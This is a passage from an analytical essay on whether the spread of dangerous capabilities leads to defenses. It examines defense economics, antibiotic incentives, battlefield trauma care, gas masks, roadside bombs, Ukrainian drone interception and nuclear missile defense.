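Society should sometimes want a defense that no company has a reason to build. Suppose a company could develop a defense for $100 million and would earn $500 million from it if an attack came. If the chance of an attack is 10%, expected revenue is only $50 million, so the company does nothing. But if the attack would do $5 billion of harm and the defense would prevent 80% of it, the expected saving is $400 million, four times the cost of development.

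If the capability then spreads and the chance of an attack rises to 30%, expected revenue rises to $150 million and the company develops the defense. If the defense is ready in time, the remaining expected harm is $300 million, and development brings the total cost to $400 million. The expected harm was $500 million before the capability spread, so the spread has helped. The total would have been lower still if the government had paid for the defense at the start. With the chance of an attack still at 10%, the remaining expected harm would have been $100 million and the total cost $200 million.

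The company in this example earns much less than its defense is worth, as real companies often do. Protection tends to benefit people who haven't paid for it. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect the neighbors, and a business that secures its computers stops intruders from using them to attack other businesses. Customers will pay for their own safety but rarely for other people's. Competitors may also copy a good idea, and a government buying in an emergency can insist on a low price, as the Union did with artificial legs.

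Demand is also uncertain until an attack happens, and it may disappear soon afterward. Miao and Popp cite a review of research on natural hazards, which found that people who experience a disaster are generally better prepared afterward, but sometimes only briefly. Disasters that do little damage have little effect on preparedness. The boom in artificial limbs ended after each war, partly because veterans stopped wanting them. Investors will hesitate to start a ten-year project if they expect fear to fade within five years.

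Public institutions can sustain research funding for longer. The United States disbanded the Committee on Medical Research after the war, but the Public Health Service took over about 40 contracts that were still open. Those contracts became the foundation for the National Institutes of Health's funding of outside researchers, which continues today.

### Harm suffered and harm feared

Almost all of this evidence is about people who responded after they had been hurt. For the claim about diffusion to hold, people must respond earlier, when they learn that others have a dangerous capability. A government or company might respond at both points, but there is much less evidence for the earlier response.

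The limited evidence available looks discouraging. Moscona and Sastry found no sign that breeders anticipated the heat, and essentially no relationship between rising heat in other countries and the direction of American crop research. Miao and Popp found that foreign disasters had a much smaller effect on patents than domestic ones, and no clear positive effect for some technologies. A foreign disaster at least shows that the danger is real, so news that strangers have acquired a capability but not yet harmed anyone would probably prompt even less private invention.

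Inventors' distance from the victims matters less when the victims can pay. Only about 4,000 of the estimated 300,000 surviving amputees of the First World War were American, but American inventors responded because their companies were selling artificial limbs to Europe.

Armed forces are a more likely exception, since part of their job is to prepare for what an enemy could do. The United States set up its wartime research organization in June 1940, a year and a half before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Gross and Sampat describe the early work as "a steady grind" that became a sprint after the attack. Fear was enough to start the program, and actual harm then sped it up, just as the anthrax letters of 2001 sped up American biodefense spending. But even in 1940, American officials had already seen Germany use its weapons to conquer much of Europe, so they were reacting to more than the weapons'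 existence.

### Antibiotic resistance

Antibiotic resistance shows that a danger can be widespread, well known and deadly without attracting much research money from drug companies. Bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs used against them, as Fleming warned in 1945. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated that resistant infections directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. Yet the World Health Organization counted only 90 antibacterial products in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 two years earlier, and considered just 15 innovative.

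A good new antibiotic can be extremely valuable to a hospital that almost never uses it, yet earn too little to keep its maker in business. Doctors hold it in reserve because every use gives bacteria another chance to become resistant. Patients who do receive it usually take it for only days or weeks, and cheap older antibiotics still work for most infections. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

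More casualties meant more sales of artificial limbs. Deaths from resistant infections, however, can rise for years without much increasing sales of a drug that doctors are trying not to use. Resistance may get little attention partly because it grows slowly and never produces a single shocking day, but seed companies responded to rising heat, which is also slow. Farmers buy seed in large quantities, and nobody asks them to save the best varieties for an emergency.

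One remedy is for a health service to pay for an antibiotic by subscription. The maker receives a fixed sum each year for keeping the drug available, however little of it doctors use. In 2022, England's National Health Service began paying up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics. A scheme for the whole United Kingdom followed in 2024, offering up to £20 million a year per drug. Members of the US Congress introduced the PASTEUR Act, a bill for similar contracts, three times between 2020 and 2023, but it did not pass.

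The first two British contracts are weak evidence on whether subscriptions lead to new drugs, because both antibiotics were already on the market. Britain is also a small part of the world market, and it set its payments to cover only its own share of the amount needed to make development worthwhile. Other countries would have to pay their shares too, and each has a reason not to, since it can buy the drug later if others fund it.

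## Learning from casualties: battlefield medicine

A threat can lead to a defense through practice as well as funding. People who treat the same injury repeatedly tend to get better at it, and wars have given doctors far more of that practice than peacetime has.

*A National Trauma Care System* (US National Academies, 2016) describes two soldiers with similar leg wounds. One got tourniquets (bands that squeeze a limb to stop the bleeding) before reaching the hospital and survived the loss of both legs. The other got them only at the hospital and died. When the second soldier's commander heard why, the unit immediately received tourniquets and training to use them.

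For doctors to learn this way, the same wound has to recur often enough for them to compare treatments, and someone has to record in one place what happened to each patient. Whoever studies the records needs the authority to change what medics do. The results also have to come quickly, as they do with severe bleeding, where the patient usually lives or dies within hours.

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military built the Joint Trauma System for this purpose. The National Academies describe its registry as the largest collection of data on combat injuries. Its staff use the registry to write treatment guidelines, and doctors in different places discuss cases by video. Britain had a similar registry, which grew out of an army doctor's work in Kosovo in the late 1990s.

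### Blood and penicillin

Doctors already knew how to match a donor to a patient before the First World War, because Karl Landsteiner had identified the main blood groups by 1901. By 1915, civilian doctors had also shown that citrate stops blood from clotting and that patients can tolerate blood treated with it. The war's main contribution was to get stored blood to the wounded. At the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, the American army doctor Oswald Robertson transfused blood stored for 14 days. *New evidence in trauma resuscitation* (Miller, 2013) calls the results remarkably successful, and military doctors used transfusion through the last year of the war.

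In the Second World War, the main advances were again in supply. Plasma, the liquid part of blood, could be dried, which made it easier to carry than whole blood. Kashuk, Peleg and colleagues (2017), in *Potential benefits of an integrated military/civilian trauma system*, credit Charles Drew with perfecting ways to separate, collect and transport blood products around 1940. The surgeon Edward Churchill then set up whole-blood banks for American forces in the Mediterranean.

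Fleming's penicillin also predated the war that made it famous. Even after companies could make enough of it, doctors had to learn how to use it on wounds, and they learned some of this from a civilian disaster. In November 1942, a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston filled the city's hospitals with burn patients. Massachusetts General Hospital was already researching burns and infected wounds, as part of an effort that began after Pearl Harbor, where about 60% of the wounded had burns.

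*Introduction to the Special Issue on Wars and Disasters* (Cancio, 2024) reports that the hospital's Champ Lyons described how antimicrobial drugs were used on the fire's victims. The army soon sent Lyons to North Africa, where he was largely responsible for introducing penicillin to the battlefield in 1943. He later ran units in Utah and New York that treated soldiers with infected wounds. The Boston patients were as useful to this work as soldiers would have been, although no enemy had injured them.

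### Iraq and Afghanistan

The best data come from the American wars in Afghanistan (from October 2001) and Iraq (from March 2003). The case fatality rate is the share of all wounded people who die, whether before or after reaching a hospital. In Afghanistan it fell from 20.0% early in the war to 8.6% later, and in Iraq from 20.4% to 10.1%. Among the most critically injured, survival rose from about 2% to 40% in Afghanistan and from about 9% to 33% in Iraq.

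These figures cover all 56,763 Americans injured in battle in the two countries through 2017. Simulations using the records of 23,699 of them suggest that the improvement prevented about 3,670 deaths. Blood transfusion accounts for 24% of that number, tourniquets for 13% and faster transport to surgery for 7.5%. More than half of the improvement therefore had other causes, possibly including body armor, better surgery and changes in the fighting. The simulations rest on associations, since nobody assigned treatments at random.

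Tourniquets are the clearest example of learning and of how slow it was. Bleeding from the arms and legs had been a leading cause of preventable death in Vietnam, but in 1992 the American military still wasn't teaching its medics to use tourniquets. A 1993–1996 review of battlefield care led to new guidelines, called Tactical Combat Casualty Care, that recommended them. Only a few units were following these guidelines when the fighting began in 2001.

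*Death on the battlefield (2001-2011)* (Eastridge, Mabry and colleagues, 2012) reports that ordinary American units began to receive modern tourniquets in late 2005, four years after the war in Afghanistan started, and that not every unit had them until after 2007. By its count, an average of 23.3 Americans a year bled to death from limb wounds before late 2005. The average fell to 17.5 in 2006 and 2007, and to 3.5 after that.

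If the final rate had applied from the beginning, about 80 of the soldiers who died before late 2005 would have lived, as would nearly 30 of those who died in the next two years. This estimate is rough because the annual figures don't account for how many soldiers were wounded. The tourniquet dates back to antiquity, so in the harm model almost all of the delay was in uptake (u) rather than development (T).

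Uptake was slow partly because doctors had consistently been taught that tourniquets were a very bad idea, according to a history of the guidelines on the medical training site Allogy. In 2005, US Central Command, which ran both wars, required everyone deploying to the region to carry a tourniquet and a dressing that helps blood clot. The order forced medical officers throughout the armed services to reconsider what they had learned. Faster transport also required an order. In 2009, Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the military to get critically wounded troops to surgery within an hour.

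The Army's 75th Ranger Regiment acted before the rest of the military. In 1998 its commander, Stanley McChrystal, made medical training one of its four priorities, alongside marksmanship, fitness and small-unit tactics. Kotwal, Montgomery and colleagues, in *Eliminating Preventable Death on the Battlefield*, studied the regiment's casualties from October 2001 to March 2010. They judged only 3% of its deaths preventable, and none of the preventable deaths occurred before the casualty reached a hospital. Rangers are unusually fit and well trained, and a different panel might have judged the deaths differently. Even so, their record suggests that other units could have made similar changes years earlier without new inventions.

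Eastridge and colleagues reviewed 4,596 deaths across the military as a whole up to June 2011 and found that 87% of the dead never reached a hospital. A panel of surgeons, pathologists and other specialists judged about a quarter of these prehospital deaths (976) potentially survivable. The true number was probably lower, because the panel assumed that every casualty could have reached a well-equipped surgical hospital at once, unhindered by enemy fire or bad weather.

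Bleeding accounted for 91% of those 976 deaths, but only about one in seven of the fatal bleeds came from an arm or leg. Two-thirds came from the trunk and the rest from places such as the neck, armpit and groin, where a tourniquet doesn't fit. Medics had no effective way to stop either kind on the battlefield, although doctors had documented the problem for nearly a century. Repeated experience had helped them spread the use of tourniquets, but it hadn't produced a treatment for these other wounds.

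The number of lives tourniquets saved is also in some doubt. One estimate is 1,000 to 2,000 Americans between 2005 and 2011, which is hard to reconcile with about 23 deaths a year from limb bleeding beforehand. The simulations suggest 474 over the whole period to 2017. The meta-analysis *Is the Use of Tourniquets More Advantageous than Other Bleeding Control Techniques* pooled nine observational studies of 3,410 military and civilian patients. About 4.0% of those who got a tourniquet before reaching the hospital died there, compared with 6.4% of the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Studies of hospital deaths probably understate the benefit because they leave out people who bled to death on the way.

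### What armies forget

Much of what American doctors learned about transfusion in Iraq would have been familiar to their predecessors in 1945. Military doctors in the Second World War gave badly bleeding soldiers whole blood along with plasma and albumin, a protein taken from plasma. Around the time of the Vietnam War, hospitals switched to separate components, mainly red cells, plasma and platelets, because components make better use of each donation and reduce the risk of infection. But nobody had run trials to see how well they worked for patients who needed a great deal of blood.

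Miller writes that doctors often gave too little of the components that help blood clot, and also gave large amounts of salt solution, which diluted the clotting components the patient had left. Anand, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Balanced Resuscitation in Trauma*, note that military doctors in Vietnam saw the lung damage that too much fluid could cause and called it "Da Nang lung". Influential studies still promoted large volumes of salt solution into the 1980s, and doctors began to return to the older approach only in the late 1990s.

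Civilian hospitals had little chance to notice the mistake, because only 2% to 3% of civilian trauma patients need a massive transfusion, compared with 7% to 8% of military ones. In Iraq, doctors again saw many such patients and sometimes ran short of components, so they drew fresh whole blood from other soldiers. The military doctor Philip Spinella told St. Louis Public Radio that patients stopped bleeding much faster with fresh whole blood than with components shipped from home. The Joint Trauma System was still widening the use of whole blood in January 2026, when it issued a new guideline on type A blood.

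Doctors can also draw the wrong lesson from casualties. A study of 252 heavily transfused patients at an American hospital in Iraq found that those who got more plasma for each unit of red cells were much less likely to die. But patients had to live long enough to receive plasma, which usually came after the red cells. In a similar study of platelets, patients in the group that got the fewest died after a median of 2.3 hours, while the first platelets typically arrived after 2.5 hours. Early death may therefore explain why many of them received so few. In a later large randomized trial, equal parts of plasma, platelets and red cells controlled bleeding better than a mix with more red cells, but mortality did not differ significantly.

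Armies often lose medical skill between wars, a pattern called the "Walker dip". Alasdair Walker, a former head of Britain's military medical services, traces it through two centuries of British wars in *The 'Walker dip'* (2018). He writes that deaths among Wellington's wounded had fallen to 9% by Waterloo in 1815. The army then shrank for nearly 40 years. In the Crimean War, 9% of casualties died on a single 36-hour voyage to the hospitals on the Bosporus. Walker blames three recurring failures: governments cut medical services more deeply than fighting forces, commanders leave doctors out of planning, and nobody writes down enough of what was learned.

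The dip was small between the two world wars because many senior doctors had served in both. Walker saw no dip in the 1991 Gulf War, but there were too few casualties to test the system properly.

American figures show a similar pattern. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania compared the fatality rate at the start of each war with the rate they expected based on the previous war. Penn Medicine reports that the rate was more than triple the expected level for much of the first year of both the Second World War and Vietnam, and at one point double in Afghanistan. In Korea, it stayed close to the expected level. The Military Health System's *Avoiding the Walker Dip* (2026) estimates that there have been 106,000 avoidable American deaths since the Second World War. That figure must include deaths in the Second World War itself, since fewer than 90,000 Americans have died in combat in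 all the wars since. The effects of lost skill are also hard to separate from those of a new enemy, new weapons or more dangerous terrain.

Even lessons that an army remembers may not fit the next war. American care in Iraq and Afghanistan depended on helicopters that could usually fly safely. In Ukraine since 2022, drones and air defenses have made evacuation near the front extremely dangerous, and wounded soldiers often wait many hours or days. A tourniquet that saves a life during a one-hour evacuation can cause the loss of a limb if it stays on all day. Doctors in Ukraine have reported such losses, including in patients who had never needed a tourniquet. Medics there have had to learn when to loosen or replace a tourniquet, which mattered much less when surgery was an hour away.

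### Does war advance medicine?

The medical historians Roger Cooter and Leo van Bergen dispute the belief that war is good for medicine, arguing that war redirects or delays medical progress as often as it advances it. The history of blood transfusion and penicillin partly supports them, because the central discoveries came before the wars. Patients who lose out when researchers switch to war work are also harder to count than soldiers who survive.

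Trauma care has also improved without a war. Kashuk and colleagues compared Israeli hospital records from 2006 and 2014, two years in which Israel fought short wars. Among civilians with severe injuries unrelated to the wars, the death rate fell from 12.1% to 9.4%. Among people severely injured in the wars, the rate hardly changed, though there were too few of them to detect a modest improvement. Kashuk and colleagues think military lessons helped civilians, since the same hospitals treat both groups, but their data don't measure how much.

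The National Academies report that 23% of Americans wounded in Vietnam died, compared with 9.3% of those wounded in Afghanistan and Iraq. Wartime learning may explain some of this improvement, but decades of mostly peacetime medicine separate those wars. In the 1990s, for example, the Air Force came up with the idea of flying intensive-care teams, which later took most critically wounded troops from Iraq and Afghanistan to Europe within three days. The military also modeled its trauma system on the civilian one (Knudson 2019), which civilians had based on experience in Korea and Vietnam.

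The decline in deaths within the recent wars is better evidence, since it happened over a few years while injuries were becoming more severe. It is strong evidence that armies learn to save their wounded during a war. It is much weaker evidence that medicine as a whole benefits, which Cooter and van Bergen dispute.

Civilians could benefit most. The National Academies estimate that the best care might prevent as many as 20% of American civilian trauma deaths, or nearly 30,000 in 2014 alone. About 6,850 American service members died in the war zones between 2001 and early 2016. If civilian services adopted what the military had learned, they could eventually save more Americans than the wars killed, but they have been slow to do so. In 2017, Kashuk and colleagues were surprised that American first responders still did not fully accept tourniquets.

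### Wounds and weapons

Doctors in these wars were responding to injuries, regardless of how many people had the weapons. Explosives caused 74% of the American deaths that Eastridge and colleagues reviewed, and the spread of roadside bombs among insurgents certainly added to the number of wounded. But a tourniquet works the same way whether a bomb, a bullet or a car crash caused the bleeding, and a single well-armed enemy could have given doctors just as much practice. The military's separate effort against the bombs themselves included jammers and armored vehicles.

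Doctors also can't start learning from casualties until people have been wounded or killed, and they learn best when some of the casualties survive. About 35% of the Americans in the review died instantly. Doctors could learn little about treatment from those deaths, and Eastridge and colleagues concluded that only preventing such injuries would help. A weapon that killed nearly everyone it reached, or that an attacker used only once, would give doctors few chances to test treatments.

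In at least one case, the spread of a weapon prompted medical research before anyone used it against the country doing the research. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the United States directed an army surgical research unit to concentrate on burns. American planners knew that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left tens of thousands of burn survivors and that no country was ready to treat so many. By 1964 the unit's doctors had developed an effective cream against burn infections, which Cancio considers arguably the most important advance in the history of burn survival.

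They could do this because they had ordinary burn patients to study. The cream has since helped burn patients around the world, but treating large numbers of them at once also requires enough intensive-care beds. In the early months of the Iraq war in 2003, officials counted the free intensive-care beds at 70 American burn centers and found an average of 167.

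## New weapons and the search for protection

Doctors can learn from the wounds a weapon causes, but armies would rather prevent them. Their attempts to protect against poison gas, roadside bombs and nuclear missiles had very different results. We can compare these attempts by how soon a first countermeasure appeared, how soon most of those at risk had one, what defense cost compared with attack, and what the attackers did next. The contest over long-range drones in Ukraine is still going on, but the figures on it are recent and unusually detailed.

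### Gas masks

On 22 April 1915, German forces released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. The Allies had early reports of German preparations, but these "were scarcely credited", according to the medical editorial *Gases in Modern Warfare* (1918).

Within days of the first gas deaths, Allied soldiers were tying wet cloth and cotton pads over their mouths. By early July, British troops in Flanders had a chemically treated cloth hood, which they called a gas helmet. In December the Germans began attacking them with phosgene, which killed a larger share of its victims than chlorine, according to *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages*. The British had expected this and had already issued an improved hood. A much better respirator, which filtered air through a canister, followed in 1916 and was standard at the front by early 1917. A crude defense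 took days to invent and 11 weeks to reach the troops, but it took nearly two years for a good respirator to become standard.

Masks worked only if soldiers kept them on. An army circular in *Circulars, Bulletins, and Reports from the C. S. O* describes men who took theirs off during or just after a bombardment, mostly without orders. Some lay down to rest in an old mill that reeked of gas, because their officers were there without masks. Armies responded with drill, alarms and training. *The Gas School of the American Expeditionary Forces* (1918) describes a course in Paris that taught American medical officers about gas poisoning.

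Deaths per casualty fell sharply, from roughly a quarter of recorded British gas-cloud casualties in the months after phosgene appeared to 2–3% of those injured by mustard gas later in the war. Better masks explain only part of this fall. The Germans introduced mustard gas in July 1917. It burned the skin and eyes as well as the lungs, so it injured far more people than it killed, and a mask protected only part of the body. *Wisdom from the past* reprints a report by British doctors who treated some of the first victims of mustard gas, 53 of whom had used their gas helmets. Most British gas casualties of the war came after the Germans began using mustard gas.

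Defense nevertheless took fairly few resources. According to *Trauma-toxicology*, about 125,000 tons of chemicals caused about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million nonfatal casualties in the war. Attackers therefore used about 1.4 tons for each death, while one mask could protect a soldier through many attacks. Commanders had hoped that gas would break the deadlock of trench warfare, but according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, it never did.

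Civilians were harder to protect than soldiers, since nobody could order them to carry a mask or drill them in using it. Britain still handed out about 38 million masks by the autumn of 1938, though no enemy had dropped gas on its cities and none ever did. People rarely prepare on such a scale for harm they only fear, and here it took a rich government that expected a war and a cheap device that engineers already understood. In 1988, Iraqi forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja, where people had almost no protection.

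### Roadside bombs

American-led forces invaded Iraq in March 2003, and by that summer insurgents' roadside bombs were killing soldiers. Troops again improvised the first countermeasure, bolting scrap metal to their trucks. In December 2004 one of them, Thomas Wilson, asked Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld why they had to dig through landfills to find it. Most vehicles leaving American bases had some armor by early 2005. Heavier vehicles designed to survive mines, known as MRAPs, arrived in large numbers only in 2007 and 2008.

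Rhodesia and South Africa had built similar mine-resistant vehicles in the 1970s, so nobody had to invent them. Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 of the vehicles in February 2005. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had known about both the threat and the vehicles for years before the invasion, yet had not bought them. As with tourniquets, most of the delay was in adopting a defense that already existed.

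The threat prompted heavy spending on defenses. A small Army task force set up in October 2003 grew into the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization, which received more than $18 billion between 2006 and 2011. The Pentagon also spent over $40 billion on more than 24,000 MRAPs.

Auditors struggled to find out what the organization's money had achieved. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2012 that the organization still lacked adequate goals for measuring its results. The Pentagon had no complete list of its own counter-bomb projects, so GAO surveyed the people running them and counted 1,340 across 45 organizations. These audits show that after six years and $18 billion, nobody could reliably tell which projects had worked, but they don't show that the projects failed.

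Jammers were probably among the successes, because insurgents switched to bombs that jammers couldn't affect. Officials said that insurgents needed several times as many bombs to cause a casualty as they had at the start. But insurgents could plant more bombs, and the number in Afghanistan roughly doubled between 2009 and 2011. The value of the MRAPs is disputed. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared Army units before and after they changed vehicles, and found that MRAPs protected soldiers no better than medium-weight armored vehicles that cost about a third as much. Supporters of the program replied that troops in an MRAP were much more likely to survive a blast.

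The counter-bomb organization estimated that an average bomb in Afghanistan cost a few hundred dollars. An MRAP cost at least half a million. This comparison is a little unfair to the defenders, since one vehicle can protect its crew for years and many bombs hit nobody. Still, only a very rich country could have paid for this defense, and it protected soldiers but not the Iraqis and Afghans who drove on the same roads in ordinary cars.

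In Iraq, bombings fell steeply after 2007, when many insurgents changed sides and the United States sent more troops. Violence of every kind fell at the same time, so a decline in the number of people who wanted to attack probably explains much of the drop in bombings.

### Drones over Ukraine

The number of countries with armed drones has risen from three in 2010 to 118 now, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. Since the autumn of 2022, Russia has attacked Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed propeller drones that fly into their targets and explode.

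Ukraine could shoot down some Shahed drones from the beginning, but often at great expense. A Shahed costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000 and a modern Patriot interceptor missile about $4 million, according to Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"* ("Up to 50 times cheaper than a Shahed"). A Patriot missile therefore costs at least 80 times as much as the drone it destroys. The article's title refers to Ukraine's solution, a small interceptor drone that costs about $1,000. When one hits a Shahed, the defender spends at most a twentieth of what the attacker does.

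Ukraine tested interceptor drones in combat in 2025, but they began to work at scale only in 2026 (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi 2026, *A war of drones*). Interceptors flew nearly 55% more missions in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March (Kossov 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*).

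Russia then turned to faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Nearly half got through in early summer, according to Muchitsch's *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (2026). Ukraine should not have been surprised. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that Russia developed the drones because Ukraine's defenses were improving, and received its first model in early 2025. Harasym and his coauthors blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the shift.

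Ukraine has been catching up since. It shot down about 55% of jet drones in September. In one week of late November it shot down 77%, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the rate at 80% for jet drones and 95% to 100% for the older drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). These figures come from a country at war, which has reasons to make its defenses look good.

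Even if the reported interception rates are accurate, they overstate the progress. Russia launched 2,730 jet drones in September, so with 55% intercepted, roughly 300 a week got past the defenses. In the late November week, the interception rate was 22 percentage points higher, but Russia was launching so many more drones that 255 still got through. Civilian deaths in October were 95% higher than a year earlier, though missiles caused some of that increase.

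The cost advantage has also become less secure. Jet drones cost Russia several times as much as the old ones, but shooting one down costs from $2,000 to $4 million (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). Serhiy Rakhmanin, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle* (2026) that engineers can design an interceptor fast enough, but that making it cheaply in large numbers is much harder. For now, F-16 fighters shoot down 40% of the jet drones that Ukraine destroys, and Drapatyi says their missiles are in short supply. The airpower researcher Justin Bronk warned in Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (2026) that the fighters can't keep flying so many hours. Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones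 and similar weapons in 2027, if the captured documents that President Zelenskyy described are genuine (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*).

Adaptations near the front stop working even sooner. David Axe, writing for the research institute CEPA, cites an estimate that each side brings out new drones and new defenses against them every two weeks to three months. In October 2025, for example, Russian vehicles began advancing in thick fog, which hid them from Ukrainian drones with ordinary cameras. Ukraine fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras that see through fog. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year.

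Countries that had only watched the war were much slower to prepare. The United States and its allies had known about cheap attack drones for years, but in March 2026 they used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked for Ukrainian help, as Livingstone (2026) describes in *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*.

### Nuclear missiles

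The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957. A first countermeasure came only about four years later, when Soviet engineers hit an incoming missile in a test in 1961. The Americans did something similar the next year, but neither country ever deployed missile defenses widely. The United States completed one defensive site, in North Dakota, in 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

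By then both superpowers were already fitting several warheads to each missile, partly to overwhelm any defense the other might build. A 1972 treaty strictly limited missile defenses on both sides. President Reagan began a much larger research program in 1983, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. It has since based 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, designed to stop a handful of missiles from a country such as North Korea. They have hit their targets in slightly more than half of their tests. A review panel for the American Physical Society estimated that the country has spent more than $350 billion on missile defense since the 1950s.

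In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield, now called Golden Dome, against attacks of any size. He later put its price at $175 billion. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch. Because satellites circle the Earth, few would be in range when needed, and the physicists calculated that stopping even one missile would take more than a thousand interceptors. Stopping ten missiles launched at once from the same place would take about ten times as many. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that orbiting interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. As of late 2026, the shield is still in development, and no country has a defense that could stop a large nuclear attack.

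Ukraine's experience with conventionally armed ballistic missiles is not encouraging either. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* reports that Ukraine often stops more than 85% of long-range drones but has intercepted only 10.2% of ballistic missiles in 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports a rate of about 8% for ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November, based on an outside estimate of how many Russia launched. Much of this failure is due to a shortage of Patriot interceptors rather than to the technology. But the shortage results from cost, and a nuclear attack would create a far worse shortage.

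A nuclear defense also has to be nearly perfect. Russia has roughly 1,500 warheads on long-range missiles. If Russia launched them all and the United States stopped 90%, the share of drones that Ukraine stopped in March, about 150 would still explode.

Governments have therefore relied on deterrence, the threat to retaliate, and on keeping the number of nuclear powers small. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Treaties, inspections, alliances and pressure have helped hold the number at nine. Limits on the largest arsenals have weakened, because the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026.

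### Does the balance ever change?

These cases might suggest that attack and defense roughly keep pace in the end, and the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues something similar in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023). His graph of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013 varies from year to year but has "almost zero long run trend", although armies went from swords to air strikes. Computing and genetic sequencing have each become at least a million times cheaper, yet hackers have not overrun the internet and biological attacks have not noticeably increased. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

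His explanation is that attackers usually have to defend themselves too. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security. If every party needs both offense and defense, a technology that favors one over the other changes less than people expect.

Ben Stewart, replying to the post, objected that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance. He listed technologies that clearly shifted it. Castles favored defenders until cannons made them obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders in the First World War. That war supports his objection, because millions died even though defense was so strong. Death rates depend heavily on how long governments are willing to keep fighting.

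Other readers pointed to the graph's logarithmic scale, on which each step up is a tenfold increase. Most of the line lies between about one and 100 deaths per 100,000 people a year. With today's population, that range runs from roughly 80,000 to eight million deaths a year. A trend would still show on this scale, so Tabarrok's observation holds, but catastrophic swings look like ordinary noise. Some readers also thought the peaks had been getting higher since 1600, though there are too few wars of that size to be sure.

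The pseudonymous writer gwern raised the problem of rare extreme events and, like Bostrom, noted that the record leaves out the worst outcomes. Weapons far more destructive than any country has built are technically feasible. The peacefulness of billions of people is no evidence that nobody would use them, since fewer than ten governments have ever been in a position to decide. The record is also short, as the nuclear age covers only about a ninth of the period in the graph.

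Tabarrok is right that new weapons often disappoint the people who introduce them, as gas did. But we can learn little from six centuries of averages about the months before a defense arrives, which matter most for diffusion. His explanation also fits some threats much better than others. Both sides in the trenches needed masks, but Iraqi insurgents had no use for an MRAP. Stewart's main example of a cheap weapon that forces a costly defense is the terrorist's homemade bomb. Wei Dai, another commenter, observed that someone who wanted to destroy the world with a biological weapon wouldn't be defending anything.

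### Why some defenses worked

| Threat | First countermeasure | General issue | Cheaper side | Attackers' next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Days | 11 weeks for a hood, nearly two years for a good respirator | Defense | Mustard gas |
| Roadside bombs | Months | About two years for basic armor, four to five for MRAPs | Attack, by far | More bombs, and bombs that jammers couldn't affect |
| Propeller drones in Ukraine | Immediate, with existing weapons | More than three years for cheap interceptors | Defense, since 2026 | Jet drones |
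| Nuclear missiles | About four years, in tests | Never | Attack, by far | More warheads |

The speed of the first countermeasure predicts very little about how widely a defense will be deployed. After long-range missiles appeared, engineers took about as long to intercept one in a test as the Pentagon took to deliver mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs) in large numbers, but missile defense never got beyond small deployments.

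The number of failures a defender can survive matters much more. Gas, roadside bombs and drones caused harm through thousands of separate attacks, so armies could rely on a poor defense while they improved it. A country under nuclear attack couldn't improve its interceptors this way, because it couldn't survive losing a few cities each month.

Protection also depends on reaching the people at risk. Armies could give every soldier a mask and punish anyone who lost it, but most civilians in these wars had to rely on what their government could do from a distance, such as shooting down incoming drones.

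Another factor is how long an attacker needs to get around the defense. German chemists took more than two years to find a gas that made masks inadequate. Russia had already been developing jet drones for over a year, so it was able to begin sending them in large numbers within about three months of Ukraine's interceptors working at scale. If attackers routinely prepare this early, defenders will have to start on the next countermeasure before the current one has reached everybody.

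The spread of a weapon affected defenses differently in each case. A single army's first attack was enough to start work on gas masks. With roadside bombs, the large number of insurgent groups probably did increase American spending, though mostly after soldiers had died. Drones are the best evidence among these cases in favor of diffusion, because the same cheap technology serves both sides. Molloy reports that Ukraine had seven companies making drones in 2022 and more than 500 by 2025. Without that industry, Ukraine could hardly have built thousands of interceptors. Nuclear weapons are the strongest evidence against diffusion. Few countries hold them, and the countries they threaten have survived so far without an adequate defense. But deterrence works only if a government knows whom to retaliate against, so it would do little to stop a weapon that thousands of unidentified people could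 use.

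## Publishing software flaws and attack tools

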